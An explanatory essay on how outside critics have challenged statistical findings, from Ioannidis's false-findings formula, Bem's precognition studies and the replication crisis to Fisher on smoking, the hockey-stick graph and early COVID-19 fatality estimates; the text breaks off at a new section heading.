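Someone also has to choose which outcome to predict. Dawes and colleagues describe a study in Pennsylvania, where interviewers rated prisoners and the parole board followed their recommendations in all but one of 743 cases. About a quarter of those released failed within a year. The interviewers' ratings barely predicted failure, with correlations of 0.06 at most, while a formula with three facts about the prisoner's record reached 0.22. But "failure" included technical breaches of parole as well as new crimes. The interviewers' ratings of how likely a prisoner was to assault someone were better at predicting the seriousness of new crimes, with a correlation of 0.27, though a record of heroin use alone reached 0.45.

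Defenders of the interviewers could also object that the study left out the roughly 15% of prisoners whom the board refused to release. Dawes and colleagues dismiss this as speculation, but the statistical problem is real, because removing the people with the worst ratings weakens any measured correlation between ratings and outcomes. The effect is probably too small to change the conclusion about the interviewers. If the ratings followed a bell curve and the board turned down the worst 15%, the standard correction would raise the correlation only from 0.06 to about 0.08.

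Accuracy may also be the wrong goal. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) criticises clinical researchers for treating prediction as an end in itself, when doctors need it to choose treatments. If a treatment is worth giving only when the chance of illness is at least 10%, correcting a patient's estimate from 12% to 8% changes whether to treat, but correcting it from 3% to 1% does not. Someone who understands the illness has to set that threshold. Recht adds that doctors and judges often weigh benefits that nobody has recorded. Whether a recorded outcome captures what people care about is a question of construct validity, an idea Meehl helped to develop.

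A formula that beats clinicians can still predict poorly. The Pennsylvania formula accounted for only about 5% of the variation in outcomes. Scimex's *AI tools fall short in predicting suicide, study finds* (2025) reports on a review of 53 studies, which found that machine-learning predictions of suicide and self-harm were too inaccurate for screening or for deciding whom to help first.

Experts contribute most by choosing and observing the facts. In a study of Hodgkin's disease, then untreatable, pathologists rated patients' biopsies on nine features they considered important and also rated overall severity. The overall rating had almost no relation to how long patients lived. A formula combining the nine ratings predicted survival modestly, so the pathologists had observed useful information but had not combined it well. Dawes and colleagues add that the exact weights in such formulas often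 matter little, as long as each fact counts in the right direction. Much of a formula's success therefore depends on which facts go into it, and in this study the pathologists chose them. Such a formula can predict an outcome without explaining it, and statisticians later argued at length about the difference between prediction and explanation.

Modern medical records make it harder to separate the expert's contribution from the formula's. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) points out that a model may gain accuracy from records of what clinicians did after forming a judgment. If doctors order a test mainly when they suspect an infection, a model can predict infection from the order alone, before any result comes back. The prediction may be accurate, but it depends on a doctor having suspected the infection first.

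## How did psychology receive its outside critics?

In papers from 1967 and 1978, Meehl also argued that his fellow psychologists tested their theories so weakly that they learned very little from a significant result. Colleagues admired the papers, but few changed how they worked. A related argument had far more effect after John Ioannidis reduced it to a short formula in 2005.

### How many positive findings are true?

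In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005), Ioannidis asked what share of a field's statistically significant findings are true. His answer starts with three numbers. R is how many true hypotheses researchers test for every false one. Power, written 1 − β, is a study's chance of detecting an effect that exists. The significance level α, usually 0.05, is the chance that a study reports an effect when none exists.

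Suppose psychologists test 1,100 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, so that R is 0.1. If their studies have a power of 0.2, they will detect 20 of the 100 true effects. They will also get significant results for 5% of the 1,000 false hypotheses, which is 50. Only 20 of their 70 positive findings are true, or about 29%. In general, for each false hypothesis the field can expect (1 − β)R true positives and α false ones, so the share of positive findings that are true, known as the positive predictive value, is

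PPV = (1 − β)R / ((1 − β)R + α).

With a power of 0.8, the same field would have 80 true findings out of 130, or 62%. *The N-Pact Factor* says many researchers wrongly assume that power stops mattering once a study has found an effect.

Ioannidis then added bias, *u*, the share of would-be negative results that researchers report as positive. If *u* is 0.1 in the low-powered field, another 8 true hypotheses and 95 false ones are reported as positive, and the PPV falls to 16%. In 2011 the psychologists Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn showed how easily such bias could arise. They simulated researchers who took four common liberties, such as measuring two outcomes and reporting the better one, or adding participants after a disappointing result. Taking all four raised the chance of a false positive from 5% to 61%.

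Anyone can check the formula, but choosing R and *u* takes knowledge of the field. Two statisticians, Goodman and Greenland (2007), criticized Ioannidis on roughly this point in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*. They agreed that false claims were more common than many people would suspect, but denied that he had proved the claim in his title. He rated a study design as more likely right than wrong only if he had given it at least an even chance to begin with, which they called circular. They blamed two of his assumptions. He had counted every result below 0.05 as equally good evidence, even one with p = 0.001, and his bias term was strong enough to outweigh the evidence from almost any study.

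Ioannidis (2007) replied that his equations work with any threshold, and that many published p-values are close to 0.05 anyway. He also pointed out that the PPV can never exceed R/(R + *u*), however good the study. If R and *u* are both 0.1, the PPV can be at most 50%. He saw this limit as a reason to reduce bias, while Goodman and Greenland saw it as a fault in the model. Their argument is stronger, because the model applies the same *u* to every study, even though a researcher who can nudge a p-value from 0.08 to 0.04 would have great trouble nudging it to 0.0001.

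They also disagreed about "hot" fields, where many teams pursue the same question. Ioannidis had written that findings there are less likely to be true. Suppose ten teams each test all 1,100 hypotheses, without bias. At least one team will get a positive result for about 89 of the true hypotheses and 401 of the false ones. Someone who hears only that a team somewhere found an effect should give it an 18% chance of being real. But if all the teams publish everything, the share of positive results that are true stays at 29%, as Goodman and Greenland argued. Having several teams can even help. *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) showed that repeating a study raises the PPV. In the example, a hypothesis that is tested twice independently and passes both times has a 62% chance of being true.

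A different objection is that real effects come in all sizes, so hypotheses don't divide into true and false. In *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?*, Neves, Tan and Amaral (2022) simulated literatures in which effects varied continuously and counted a hypothesis as true if its effect was large enough to matter. Under Ioannidis's other assumptions, most of his scenarios still produced more false positive findings than true ones.

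People dispute the other assumptions. Jager and Leek (2013), in *Empirical estimates suggest most published medical research is true*, tried to estimate the error rate from data instead. They collected the p-values in the abstracts of 77,430 papers from five leading medical journals and put the share of false positives at 14%. Authors choose which results go into an abstract, so the true figure may be higher. The estimate is also weak evidence about psychology, where studies were usually much smaller than the trials in those journals.

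### Nine experiments on precognition

In 2011 the social psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments, with more than 1,000 participants, that seemed to show people sensing the future. In the first, 100 Cornell students guessed which of two curtains on a screen hid a picture. The computer chose the picture's position only after they had guessed. When the picture was erotic, the students were right 53.1% of the time, with p = 0.01. Eight of the nine experiments gave significant results.

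The journal printed Bem's paper alongside a critique by Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and three colleagues, psychologists specialising in statistical methods. Their objection, which required no theory of precognition, was that Bem had mixed exploring data with testing a hypothesis. His first experiment had also used neutral, negative, positive and romantic pictures, and the students could not foresee any of those. Even with no real effect, testing five kinds of picture gives about a 23% chance of at least one "significant" result.

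The critics also reanalysed Bem's results with Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. The data from the first experiment were only about 1.6 times more probable if precognition existed than if it didn't, even though the p-value was 0.01. They judged that one of Bem's ten main tests gave substantial evidence for precognition, three gave substantial evidence against it and six gave evidence too weak to matter.

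Bem replied with the statistician Jessica Utts and a third colleague. A Bayes factor depends on how large the effect is expected to be if it exists, and the critics had used a standard setting that gave even odds to an effect bigger than one standard deviation. Effects in psychology are rarely that large, and Bem's averaged about a fifth of a standard deviation. Bem and his colleagues calculated that, with smaller expected effects, the nine experiments together favoured precognition by more than 10,000 to one. They were right that the critics' numbers depended on an assumption that should vary by field. But a Bayes factor of 10,000 is weak evidence if the experimenter chose some of the comparisons after seeing the data, and it would hardly move someone who began, as Wagenmakers thought reasonable, with odds of 10²⁰ to one against precognition.

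New experiments did more to settle the matter than either analysis. Three psychologists repeated Bem's last experiment three times and found no effect, but the journal that had published his paper rejected theirs under its policy of not publishing replications. The following year, however, it published seven further experiments, with 3,289 participants in all, whose average effect was close to zero. Nelson, a psychologist who had helped simulate the four liberties, was a co-author.

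### A ratio to five significant digits

Bem's critics were psychologists, but the group that debunked the "positivity ratio" was more mixed. Nicholas Brown had worked in computing and was studying psychology part-time, Alan Sokal was a physicist, and Harris Friedman was a psychologist.

A 2005 paper by Barbara Fredrickson, a leading researcher on positive emotions, and the consultant Marcial Losada claimed that people flourish if they have between 2.9013 and 11.6346 positive emotions for every negative one. By April 2013 other scholars had cited it 322 times. Brown, Sokal and Friedman (2013) challenged the paper in *The Complex Dynamics of Wishful Thinking* and worked out where the lower number came from.

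Losada had recorded business teams of eight people in meetings and coded what they said. He then borrowed the Lorenz equations, a simplified model of how a heated fluid circulates. They contain three constants, σ, *b* and *r*, and a steady flow becomes unstable, giving way to chaotic motion, when *r* passes

σ(σ + b + 3) / (σ − b − 1).

With σ = 10 and *b* = 8/3, this comes to 24.7368. Losada set *r* equal to a count of connections between team members, and he and Fredrickson treated chaotic motion as flourishing. To turn *r* into a ratio of positive to negative remarks, he subtracted 17 and divided by *b*, which gives 2.9013. The 17 was one more than the starting value of his computer simulation.

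None of these constants came from measurements of emotion. Barry Saltzman, who studied fluid flow, chose σ = 10 in 1962 as a convenient illustration. With σ = 16, the equations behave much the same, but the critical positivity ratio becomes 4.17. Brown and colleagues also found no evidence that Losada had matched the equations to his recordings or had reason to expect moods to follow them.

Brown and colleagues attacked the evidence for a tipping point, mostly on mathematical grounds. They did not dispute that a higher ratio of positive to negative emotions is usually better, and they said they could not prove that no tipping point existed. Fredrickson and Losada withdrew the model, but Fredrickson argued that studies of people still supported the ratio and that a tipping point deserved further tests.

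In *The Persistence of Wishful Thinking* (2014), the critics went further and argued that the tipping point probably did not exist. The 2005 paper had compared 36 flourishing students, whose ratios averaged 3.2, with 51 others, whose ratios averaged 2.3. Fredrickson no longer had the raw data, but the published test statistic implied a standard deviation of about 1.8 in each group. Assuming a bell curve, the critics estimated that 36% of the non-flourishing students had ratios above 2.9013, the proposed tipping point. A bell curve fits poorly because a ratio can't be negative, but a skewed curve (a lognormal) with the same mean and spread still puts about a quarter of them above that value. A sharp threshold would be very unlikely to produce those numbers. Outsiders could rebut the claim because psychologists had already published the evidence.

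The mathematician Andrés Navas had made a similar criticism of Losada's work in a French mathematics magazine two years before Brown and his co-authors did. They learned of it only after their own paper appeared in *American Psychologist*.

### Averages that cannot exist

Brown's next project required even less knowledge of psychology. He and James Heathers devised a check on published averages called GRIM (granularity-related inconsistency of means). If 20 people rate their mood in whole numbers from 1 to 7, their ratings must add up to a whole number. A total of 69 gives an average of 3.45 and a total of 70 gives 3.50, so a reported average of 3.47 is impossible.

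In *The GRIM Test*, Brown and Heathers checked 260 recent articles in leading psychology journals for impossible averages. Of the 71 articles they could test, 36 contained at least one impossible average, and 16 contained several. They asked for the data behind 21 articles and received it for nine. All nine contained at least one reporting error.

An impossible average does not prove fraud. It can also come from a typing error or a skipped question. If one of the 20 people did not answer, for example, 19 answers adding up to 66 would give an average of 3.47. The check works only for small samples, because with 100 people or more every average to two decimal places is possible. Within those limits, it is about as close to purely content-neutral criticism as anything in this field, since the critic has to know only how many people answered and whether they answered in whole numbers.

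### Replications and the question of context

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 researchers led by the psychologist Brian Nosek, published the results of repeating 100 studies from three leading psychology journals. Of the original studies, 97% had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. The effects in the replications were on average half as large as in the originals. People soon spoke of a "replication crisis".

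Many psychologists answered that the replicators had misunderstood the studies they were copying. Daniel Gilbert and three colleagues, including the political methodologist Gary King, made this case in 2016. In one replication, researchers asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon, whereas the original researchers had asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service. Gilbert's group also reported that replications succeeded about 60% of the time when the original authors had endorsed the replication plan, and 15% of the time otherwise. This gap could mean that the original authors had spotted real flaws in the plans, or that they withheld approval when they doubted their own results.

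Researchers have since tested the objection. Jay Van Bavel and colleagues had raters judge how much each of the 100 topics depended on time, place or culture, and found that the more dependent ones replicated slightly less often. But social psychology topics scored high on this scale and may have replicated badly for unrelated reasons. When Yoel Inbar looked at social and cognitive psychology separately, the link disappeared. A project called Many Labs 2 repeated 28 findings with samples from 36 countries and territories. About half replicated, and the ones that failed mostly failed everywhere.

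Many Labs 5, published in 2020, was the most direct test of whether replications failed for lack of expertise. It repeated ten of the 2015 replications whose plans the original authors had criticised beforehand. Several laboratories ran each study with both the old plan and one revised after expert review. The median correlation was 0.37 in the original studies, 0.04 under the old plans and 0.05 under the revised ones. Missing expertise may well have spoiled individual replications, but it can't explain much of the gap between the original and replication results in these ten.

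The largest recent project, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026), tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers across the social sciences, published between 2009 and 2018. The team used the original materials where they could and had other researchers review each plan in advance. By the usual test, a significant result in the same pattern as the original, 49.3% of the papers replicated. Psychology's rate was about the same, at 49.0%. The typical correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

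Tyner and colleagues also tried 12 other definitions of success, and the rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. They add that a failed replication can itself be wrong, so the 49% should not be read as the share of findings that are true. In nearly 10% of papers, the replication found a significant pattern opposite to the original. If there were no effect, chance would produce a significant result in the wrong direction only about 2.5% of the time. This gives some support to the context objection, since some of those effects may really differ between settings.

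### "Methodological terrorism"

By 2016 much of the criticism had moved to blogs and social media. That September a draft column by Susan Fiske, a Princeton psychologist and former president of the Association for Psychological Science, leaked online. She accused unnamed critics of "methodological terrorism", objecting more to their conduct than to their statistics. She argued that journals have editors and reviewers and give authors a chance to reply, while online critics could attack people's character and motives unchecked. She wrote that the attacks were driving students out of the field and that junior researchers feared for their careers.

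Andrew Gelman, a statistician and political scientist at Columbia University, answered at length on his blog. He had commented on an early draft of the positivity-ratio critique, and he had criticised several papers that Fiske had accepted as an editor, including one that claimed hurricanes with female names kill more people. Gelman objected that she gave no names or examples, so nobody could check her accusations. He also argued that journals made corrections slow and difficult, while authors promoted their findings in the press and popular talks. He thought that if researchers publicise their claims, critics may answer in public too. He mentioned that Brown had found miscalculated test statistics in a 2005 paper that Fiske had co-written. Fiske and her co-authors had corrected them and maintained that their conclusions still held.

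The two were partly arguing about different things. A critic's rudeness has no bearing on whether a test statistic is correct, and Fiske did not defend the research itself. But she had reason to worry about how critics treated people, because personal attacks can harm someone without making the evidence any clearer. Amy Cuddy, a former student of hers, had become famous for claiming that standing in confident poses changes people's hormones and behaviour. After a larger study failed to find most of those effects, she faced years of online criticism. *The New York Times Magazine* reported in 2017 that some of it was personal, and that she had left her tenure-track job at Harvard.

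When the association published Fiske's column, the word "terrorism" was gone. Journals adopted much of what the critics wanted, though several changes had begun before the quarrel. Hundreds of journals now offer Registered Reports, in which editors accept or reject a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the results. *Psychological Science*, one of the field's leading journals, began using software to recalculate the p-values in submitted papers, and since 2024 it has required authors to share their data unless they have a good reason not to. In a 2021 comparison by Anne Scheel and colleagues, the first hypothesis was supported in 44% of Registered Reports and 96% of ordinary psychology papers, which suggests that the format makes a large difference. Researchers may also use it for riskier ideas, which would account for some of the gap.

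### The reformers' own retraction

In November 2023 a group of leading reformers, including Nosek and Nelson, published a paper announcing that the new methods worked. John Protzko managed the project, in which four laboratories spent six years making discoveries and repeating one another's experiments. They used large samples, openly shared materials and preregistration, which means recording hypotheses and analyses before seeing the data. The Center for Open Science, which Nosek runs, said in its announcement *the reforms are working* that the laboratories had made 16 discoveries and that the effects in the replications were on average 97% as large as in the original laboratory's test. The *Science* news report *Scientific rigor proponents retract paper on benefits of scientific rigor* later gave the replication rate as 86%, compared with 30% to 70% in some other analyses.

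Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer compared the paper with the project's records. In *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, they showed that the study was originally meant to test whether effects shrink merely because scientists investigate them. One of the study's authors believed that such a "decline effect" might overturn accepted laws of nature. The team found no sign of it and put most of those results in a supplement. They had not preregistered the replicability analyses behind the paper's main claim, although they claimed in the paper that they had.

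The design also could not show that the reforms had caused the high replication rate, because all four laboratories used all the methods, leaving no comparison group. The laboratories may have chosen effects that were easy to find.

After an investigation of more than seven months, *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024. The journal had asked Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who had already criticised the paper on Gelman's blog, to review it. In *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024), she explains that she agreed partly because, as an outsider with no ties to the authors or their movement, she would find it easier to be honest. She found that the paper used "original discoveries" sometimes for effects from pilot studies and sometimes for effects from the later confirmatory tests. The authors claimed to have preregistered the pilots too,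 but she could find only a handful of those preregistrations.

*Science paper about importance of scientific rigor retracted* (Hill, 2024) quotes the authors as saying they were "embarrassed by our elementary errors". In the comments under Hullman's post, one of the critics rejected that description because the paper had obscured the study's original purpose and withheld results that did not fit. Two earlier reviewers had also complained about missing details of the pilots, but the journal published the paper anyway. An earlier post on the same blog, *of course its preregistered just give me a sec* (2023), suggests that the reputation of authors like Nosek may have made reviewers less inclined to look for the preregistration.

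Gelman did not oppose the retraction, but he commented that unjustified causal claims and missing preregistrations are common, and that journals would have to retract vast numbers of papers if they applied the same standard to everyone. Hullman came to doubt whether advocates of open science were helping at all, a much larger claim than the one she had checked. The retraction removed one piece of evidence for the reforms but provided none against them. Larger samples still raise a study's power, which by Ioannidis's formula should make its positive findings more likely to be true.

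## Can a critic be right about the method and wrong about the conclusion?

In the 1950s the statistician R. A. Fisher, who had worked out the principles of the randomised experiment, argued that nobody had shown that smoking causes lung cancer. Fifty years later two Canadians found a statistical error behind a well-known graph of past temperatures. But smoking does cause lung cancer, and later studies have largely confirmed the graph. Both criticisms weakened a piece of evidence, and people then used them to reject the conclusion.

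### Fisher on smoking

The physician Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared about 1,500 lung cancer patients with a similar number of people in hospital for other reasons. Their first results, in 1950, showed that cigarette smokers, especially heavy smokers, were more common among the cancer patients. Fisher was correcting someone who knew statistics. In *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics* (1958), he described Hill as a past president of the Royal Statistical Society.

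Fisher's main objection was that people choose whether to smoke. In a field trial the experimenter assigns fertiliser to plots by chance, so nothing about the soil can explain which plots got it. The equivalent for smoking would be to make a thousand teenagers smoke 30 cigarettes a day and forbid a thousand others to smoke. Nobody could run that experiment, so he thought researchers had to rule out other explanations first. *Alleged Dangers of Cigarette-Smoking* (1957), a pair of Fisher's letters to the *British Medical Journal*, suggested that the early stages of cancer might lead people to smoke, or that some people's genes might make them likely both to smoke and to develop lung cancer.

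Fisher, who had held a chair of genetics at Cambridge, looked for evidence of the genetic explanation. In German data that he reported in *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes* (1958), 12 of 51 pairs of identical male twins had clearly different smoking habits, compared with 16 of 31 fraternal pairs. A critic replied that identical twins might copy each other more. Fisher answered in *Cancer and Smoking* (1958) that 23 of 27 pairs of identical twins separated at birth or soon after had similar habits. This was reasonable evidence that genes influence smoking. But his explanation depended on the same genes also causing lung cancer, and his evidence for that was little more than the fact that different strains of mice get cancer at different rates.

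Fisher had a better point about inhaling. Doll and Hill had asked their patients whether they inhaled, and those with cancer did so slightly less often than the others. The editorial *Cigarettes and cancer* (1950) called this unexpected. If smoke causes cancer by reaching the lungs, inhalers should get cancer more often. Heavy smokers were also more likely to inhale than light smokers, so the cancer patients should have included more inhalers even if inhaling had no effect. In *Inhaling* (1959), Fisher compared men who smoked similar amounts and calculated that inhalers had over 10% fewer cancers than he would expect from the non-inhalers' figures. He asked why the researchers had not told the public to inhale. He also complained, fairly, that they had dropped the question from their next study, of 40,000 doctors, who would have understood the term "inhale".

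In 1957 Fisher claimed only that the data could not exclude his alternative explanations. By 1958 he thought a common cause "more likely", and warned that blaming cigarettes might lead people to overlook "other and more genuine causes". In the preface to *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy* (1959), he called the conclusions about cigarettes "fallacious". His new evidence was about who smokes, and it could not support so strong a claim about what causes cancer.

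Fisher was also a scientific consultant to the Tobacco Manufacturers Standing Committee, as a minister told Parliament on 8 July 1957, two days after Fisher's first letter appeared (Hansard 1957). In *When Genius Errs*, Stolley (1991) thinks that this work and Fisher's own smoking may have influenced him, but also faults him for not examining all the data. The second criticism matters more, because his consulting work did not change the twin figures. Still, the industry needed only an argument that undercut the case against cigarettes, since it could keep selling them as long as the question seemed open. In *How can a top scientist be so confidently wrong?* (2022), Andrew Gelman points to historians' accounts of how cigarette companies promoted bad science and damaged trust in science generally.

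### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

Jerome Cornfield, another statistician, took Fisher's genetic explanation seriously and worked out what would have to be true for it to hold. He and five co-authors published their reply in 1959. Zwahlen (2009), in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*, mentions that Cornfield had no degree in statistics.

Suppose that smoking is harmless and a gene does all the damage. A share *s* of smokers and a smaller share *n* of non-smokers carry the gene. Carriers get lung cancer at a rate *a*, and everyone else at a lower rate *b*. The smokers' risk divided by the non-smokers' risk is then

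[b + s(a − b)] / [b + n(a − b)].

Adding *b* to the top and bottom can only move the ratio towards 1, just as adding 1 to both parts of 9/1 gives 10/2, or 5. The ratio is therefore largest, at *s*/*n*, when *b* is zero. Smokers had about nine times the risk of non-smokers, so the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. If half of all smokers carried it, at most one non-smoker in 18 could. Heavy smokers had about 60 times the risk, so even if all of them carried the gene, at most one non-smoker in 60 could.

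Those are minimum requirements, and a gene exactly nine times as common among smokers would produce the whole difference only if nobody without it ever got lung cancer. *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios* (Leppälä, 2023) gives a sharper limit, which Peng Ding and Tyler VanderWeele worked out. If the gene is *A* times as common among smokers and multiplies the risk of cancer by *B*, it can make smokers' risk at most AB / (A + B − 1) times that of nonsmokers. When *A* and *B* are equal, each has to be about 17.5 to produce a ninefold difference.

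*Generalized Cornfield conditions for the risk difference* (Ding and VanderWeele, 2014) credits this approach with settling the question, but the algebra shows only what Fisher would have had to find to explain away the link between smoking and lung cancer. *Smoking and lung cancer*, by Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues, also relied on a biological claim, that "no such agent has been found or suggested" (quoted in *Semiparametric sensitivity analysis*, 2021). Judging that claim required some knowledge of genes, hormones and smokers' habits.

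Geneticists have since linked a region of chromosome 15 to both heavy smoking and lung cancer, so Fisher's guess was partly right. However, *Chromosome 15q25 (CHRNA3-CHRNA5) Variation Impacts Indirectly on Lung Cancer Risk* puts the relative risk at only about 1.3. A gene that multiplies risk by 1.3 cannot by itself make smokers more than 1.3 times as likely to get cancer, even if every smoker carries it and no non-smoker does. Some researchers think the gene raises the risk only because it makes people smoke more.

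### What settled the smoking question

One of Fisher's arguments failed because he overlooked how slowly lung cancer develops. He noticed that the disease was increasing faster in men, although smoking had increased more among women, and concluded that smoking could not explain the increase. But American women took up cigarettes in large numbers only in the 1920s and 1930s, so many had not smoked long enough to develop cancer. They also smoked less. In 1955 about 7% of American men aged 55 and over smoked more than a pack a day, compared with 0.6% of women. Men were dying of lung cancer at about five times the rate of women, but the ratio fell to 1.4 when researchers allowed for differences in smoking.

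*Causation, mediation and explanation* argues that the rapid rise in lung cancer effectively refuted the genetic hypothesis, because a population's genes hardly change in a few decades. But Fisher had never meant genes to explain the rise, which he attributed partly to better diagnosis and the growth of cities. However, smokers had far more lung cancer than non-smokers in both town and country, so city life could not replace smoking as the explanation.

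In laboratory studies, tobacco tar caused cancer in animals. Pathologists found abnormal cells in the airways of people who had died without lung cancer, and these cells were rare in non-smokers and more common in people who had smoked more cigarettes. People who quit smoking had a lower risk, which fell further the longer ago they had stopped. Fisher had dismissed the evidence on quitters as the original association in another form, since people who manage to stop might differ genetically from those who don't. But a genetic difference does not easily explain why the risk depended on the number of years since quitting. The inhaling result did not hold up either, as four later studies found the opposite.

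Twins eventually provided a direct test of Fisher's idea. In *Lung cancer, genetic predisposition and smoking*, Hjelmborg, Korhonen and colleagues followed 3,274 pairs of identical Nordic twins in which one had smoked and the other never had. In 40 pairs one twin developed lung cancer, and in 35 of those it was the smoker. If genes alone were responsible, the cases should have split about evenly, and the chance of 35 or more occurring in the smokers would be less than one in a million.

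Most scientists had accepted the link long before that. Zwahlen points out that Cornfield's group could not refute every objection in 1959. They compared how well each explanation accounted for all the evidence together. Fisher's alternatives could explain one finding at a time but usually needed a new assumption for the next.

### The hockey stick

In 1998 the climatologist Michael Mann and two colleagues, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes, used tree rings, corals, ice cores and other natural records to estimate the northern hemisphere's temperature back to 1400. A year later they extended the estimate back to the year 1000. Their graph sloped gently downwards for nine centuries and then rose sharply in the twentieth, like an ice hockey stick. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change displayed it prominently in its 2001 report. Stephen McIntyre, who had worked in the mining industry,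 and Ross McKitrick, an economist, tried to reproduce the graph, and in 2005 they described an error in how Mann's team had processed the tree rings.

Mann's team had 70 series of North American tree rings reaching back to 1400, and condensed them with **principal component analysis**. This method finds the weighted combination of the series that captures the most variation, then the one that captures the most of what is left, and so on. An analyst normally begins by subtracting each series' average over the whole period, so that the series varies around zero. Mann's team instead subtracted the average for 1902 to 1980, the period over which they compared the tree rings with thermometer readings.

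Subtracting a series' recent average makes no difference if that average matches its long-run level. But if trees grew unusually fast after 1902, the subtraction leaves most of the earlier centuries well below zero. The method measures variation by squaring distances from zero, so it treats such a series as highly variable. If the series has variance *V* and its recent average differs from its full average by *d*, its apparent variance is *V* + *d*². The method also adds *de* to the covariance of two series with recent shifts of *d* and *e*, so they seem to move together more than they do.

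Suppose ten series, each with a variance of 1, run one standard deviation above their long-run average during the last sixth of the record and are otherwise unrelated. Their shared shift gives any two of them a covariance of 0.2. Twenty other series, also with a variance of 1, have no recent shift but share a different pattern that gives any two of them a covariance of 0.3. The method scores a group's common pattern by adding the variance of one series to the covariance multiplied by the number of other series in the group. With correct centring, the ten series score 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 and the twenty score 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the larger group's pattern ranks first. Centring on the last sixth adds 1 to every variance and covariance among the ten, which raises their score to 2 + 9 × 1.2 = 12.8 and moves their pattern into first place. Series that dip at the end can contribute too, because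 the method can flip them by giving them negative weights.

McIntyre and McKitrick applied the team's procedure to random series that drifted as tree rings do but contained no information about climate. The first component had a hockey-stick shape more than 99% of the time, compared with about 15% under the usual centring. In the real data, that shape came mainly from bristlecone pines in the western United States, and it moved from the first component to the fourth when they centred the series correctly. The climate scientist Peter Huybers agreed that there was a bias but argued that they had exaggerated it by not scaling the series to equal variance.

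### Did the error change the temperatures?

In 2006 the statistician Edward Wegman and two colleagues supported McIntyre and McKitrick in a report for a congressional committee. They concluded that Mann's analysis could not support the claim that the 1990s were the warmest decade of the millennium. This was a fair undercutting criticism. Wegman also told Congress that a wrong method with a correct answer is still bad science. That is a reasonable standard for judging a paper, but it doesn't help determine whether the answer is correct. Wegman and his colleagues did not calculate how much the temperature curve would have changed if Mann's team had centred the data properly.

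The National Research Council, which advises the US government, published a report the same year. Most of its committee were climate researchers, but two members, Peter Bloomfield and Douglas Nychka, were statisticians. The committee also advised against the team's centring, but found that it had not unduly influenced the estimates of average temperature. It had high confidence that the late twentieth century was warmer than any comparable period in the previous 400 years, and considered the same claim plausible for the previous thousand. It had much less confidence in claims about single decades or years, so Mann's team had claimed too much precision.

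The error mattered little because the components were only an intermediate step. Mann's team weighted each one by how well it matched the thermometer readings, whatever its rank. A hockey-stick pattern ranked fourth could still shape the result, provided the analysts kept at least four components. McIntyre and McKitrick kept two, as the original team had, and estimated much warmer temperatures for the fifteenth century. Mann's team replied that a standard rule for choosing how many components to keep would retain five once the data were correctly centred. In 2007 Eugene Wahl and Caspar Ammann repeated the reconstruction with several versions of this step, including one that skipped the components altogether. Their corrections changed the temperature estimates for the early fifteenth century by about 0.1°C at most.

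All of these calculations assumed that bristlecone pines record temperature. Their recent growth might partly reflect extra carbon dioxide or damaged bark, and the National Research Council committee advised researchers to avoid trees with such damage. Settling that question requires knowledge of trees, however the data are centred. Reconstructions based on other records are therefore a better check than another analysis of the same pines. In 2019 the PAGES 2k Consortium, an international group, applied seven statistical methods to records from around the world and found that the fastest warming of the past 2,000 years occurred in the second half of the twentieth century. But many newer reconstructions show larger temperature swings in earlier centuries than Mann's did, so his probably understated how much temperatures varied then.

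Fisher went beyond his own criticism, but in the climate dispute mostly readers did so. McIntyre and McKitrick said they were not proposing their own temperature history, yet opponents of climate policy cited the error as a reason to doubt that people were warming the planet. The National Research Council committee pointed out that reconstructions of past temperatures were never the main evidence for human-caused warming. Thermometers show the recent warming directly, and physicists had worked out that carbon dioxide traps heat long before the hockey stick graph appeared.

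## What went wrong in the early COVID-19 fatality estimates?

In March 2020 John Ioannidis, whose 2005 paper had argued that most published research findings are false, complained that the evidence on COVID-19 was also unreliable. As a physician and professor of epidemiology at Stanford, he was hardly an outsider to the subject, and much of his complaint was right. But within a month he had also made a forecast that proved badly wrong and co-authored a study that statisticians soon severely criticized.

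### The case for better data

Ioannidis argued in *A fiasco in the making?* (2020), an essay for the medical news site STAT, that governments were closing schools and businesses without knowing how many people had caught the virus. The World Health Organization's fatality rate of 3.4% covered only diagnosed patients, and doctors were mostly testing people who were already very ill. Governments needed the **infection fatality rate**, the share of all infected people, diagnosed or not, who die. To estimate it, Ioannidis wanted researchers to regularly test random samples of the population.

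He made his own rough estimate from the *Diamond Princess*, a quarantined cruise ship. About 700 people on board had caught the virus and seven had died, or 1%, but the passengers were mostly elderly. When he adjusted for the younger US population, the rate fell to 0.125%. Because there were only seven deaths, he considered anything from 0.05% to 1% reasonable.

As an illustration, he then calculated that if 0.3% of infected people died and 1% of Americans caught the virus, about 10,000 Americans would die, which he thought would be hard to notice among a normal year's flu deaths. The 0.3% came from the middle of his range of fatality rates, but he gave no reason for the 1%. Almost nobody was immune to the new virus, and in his own worst case it infected 60% of the world. If 60% of Americans caught it, his range would imply between 100,000 and 2 million deaths. The toll depended heavily on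 how far the virus would spread, which the deaths on the ship could not show.

Many readers took Ioannidis's figure of 10,000 deaths as a prediction. *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner, 2020) calls this a distortion, because he had offered the figure as one of two extreme scenarios, the other being tens of millions of deaths worldwide. He never predicted 10,000 deaths, but he did not treat the two scenarios evenly. He wrote that he did not "espouse" the pessimistic one, and he attached no such disclaimer to the 10,000 figure.

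### Fifty positive tests

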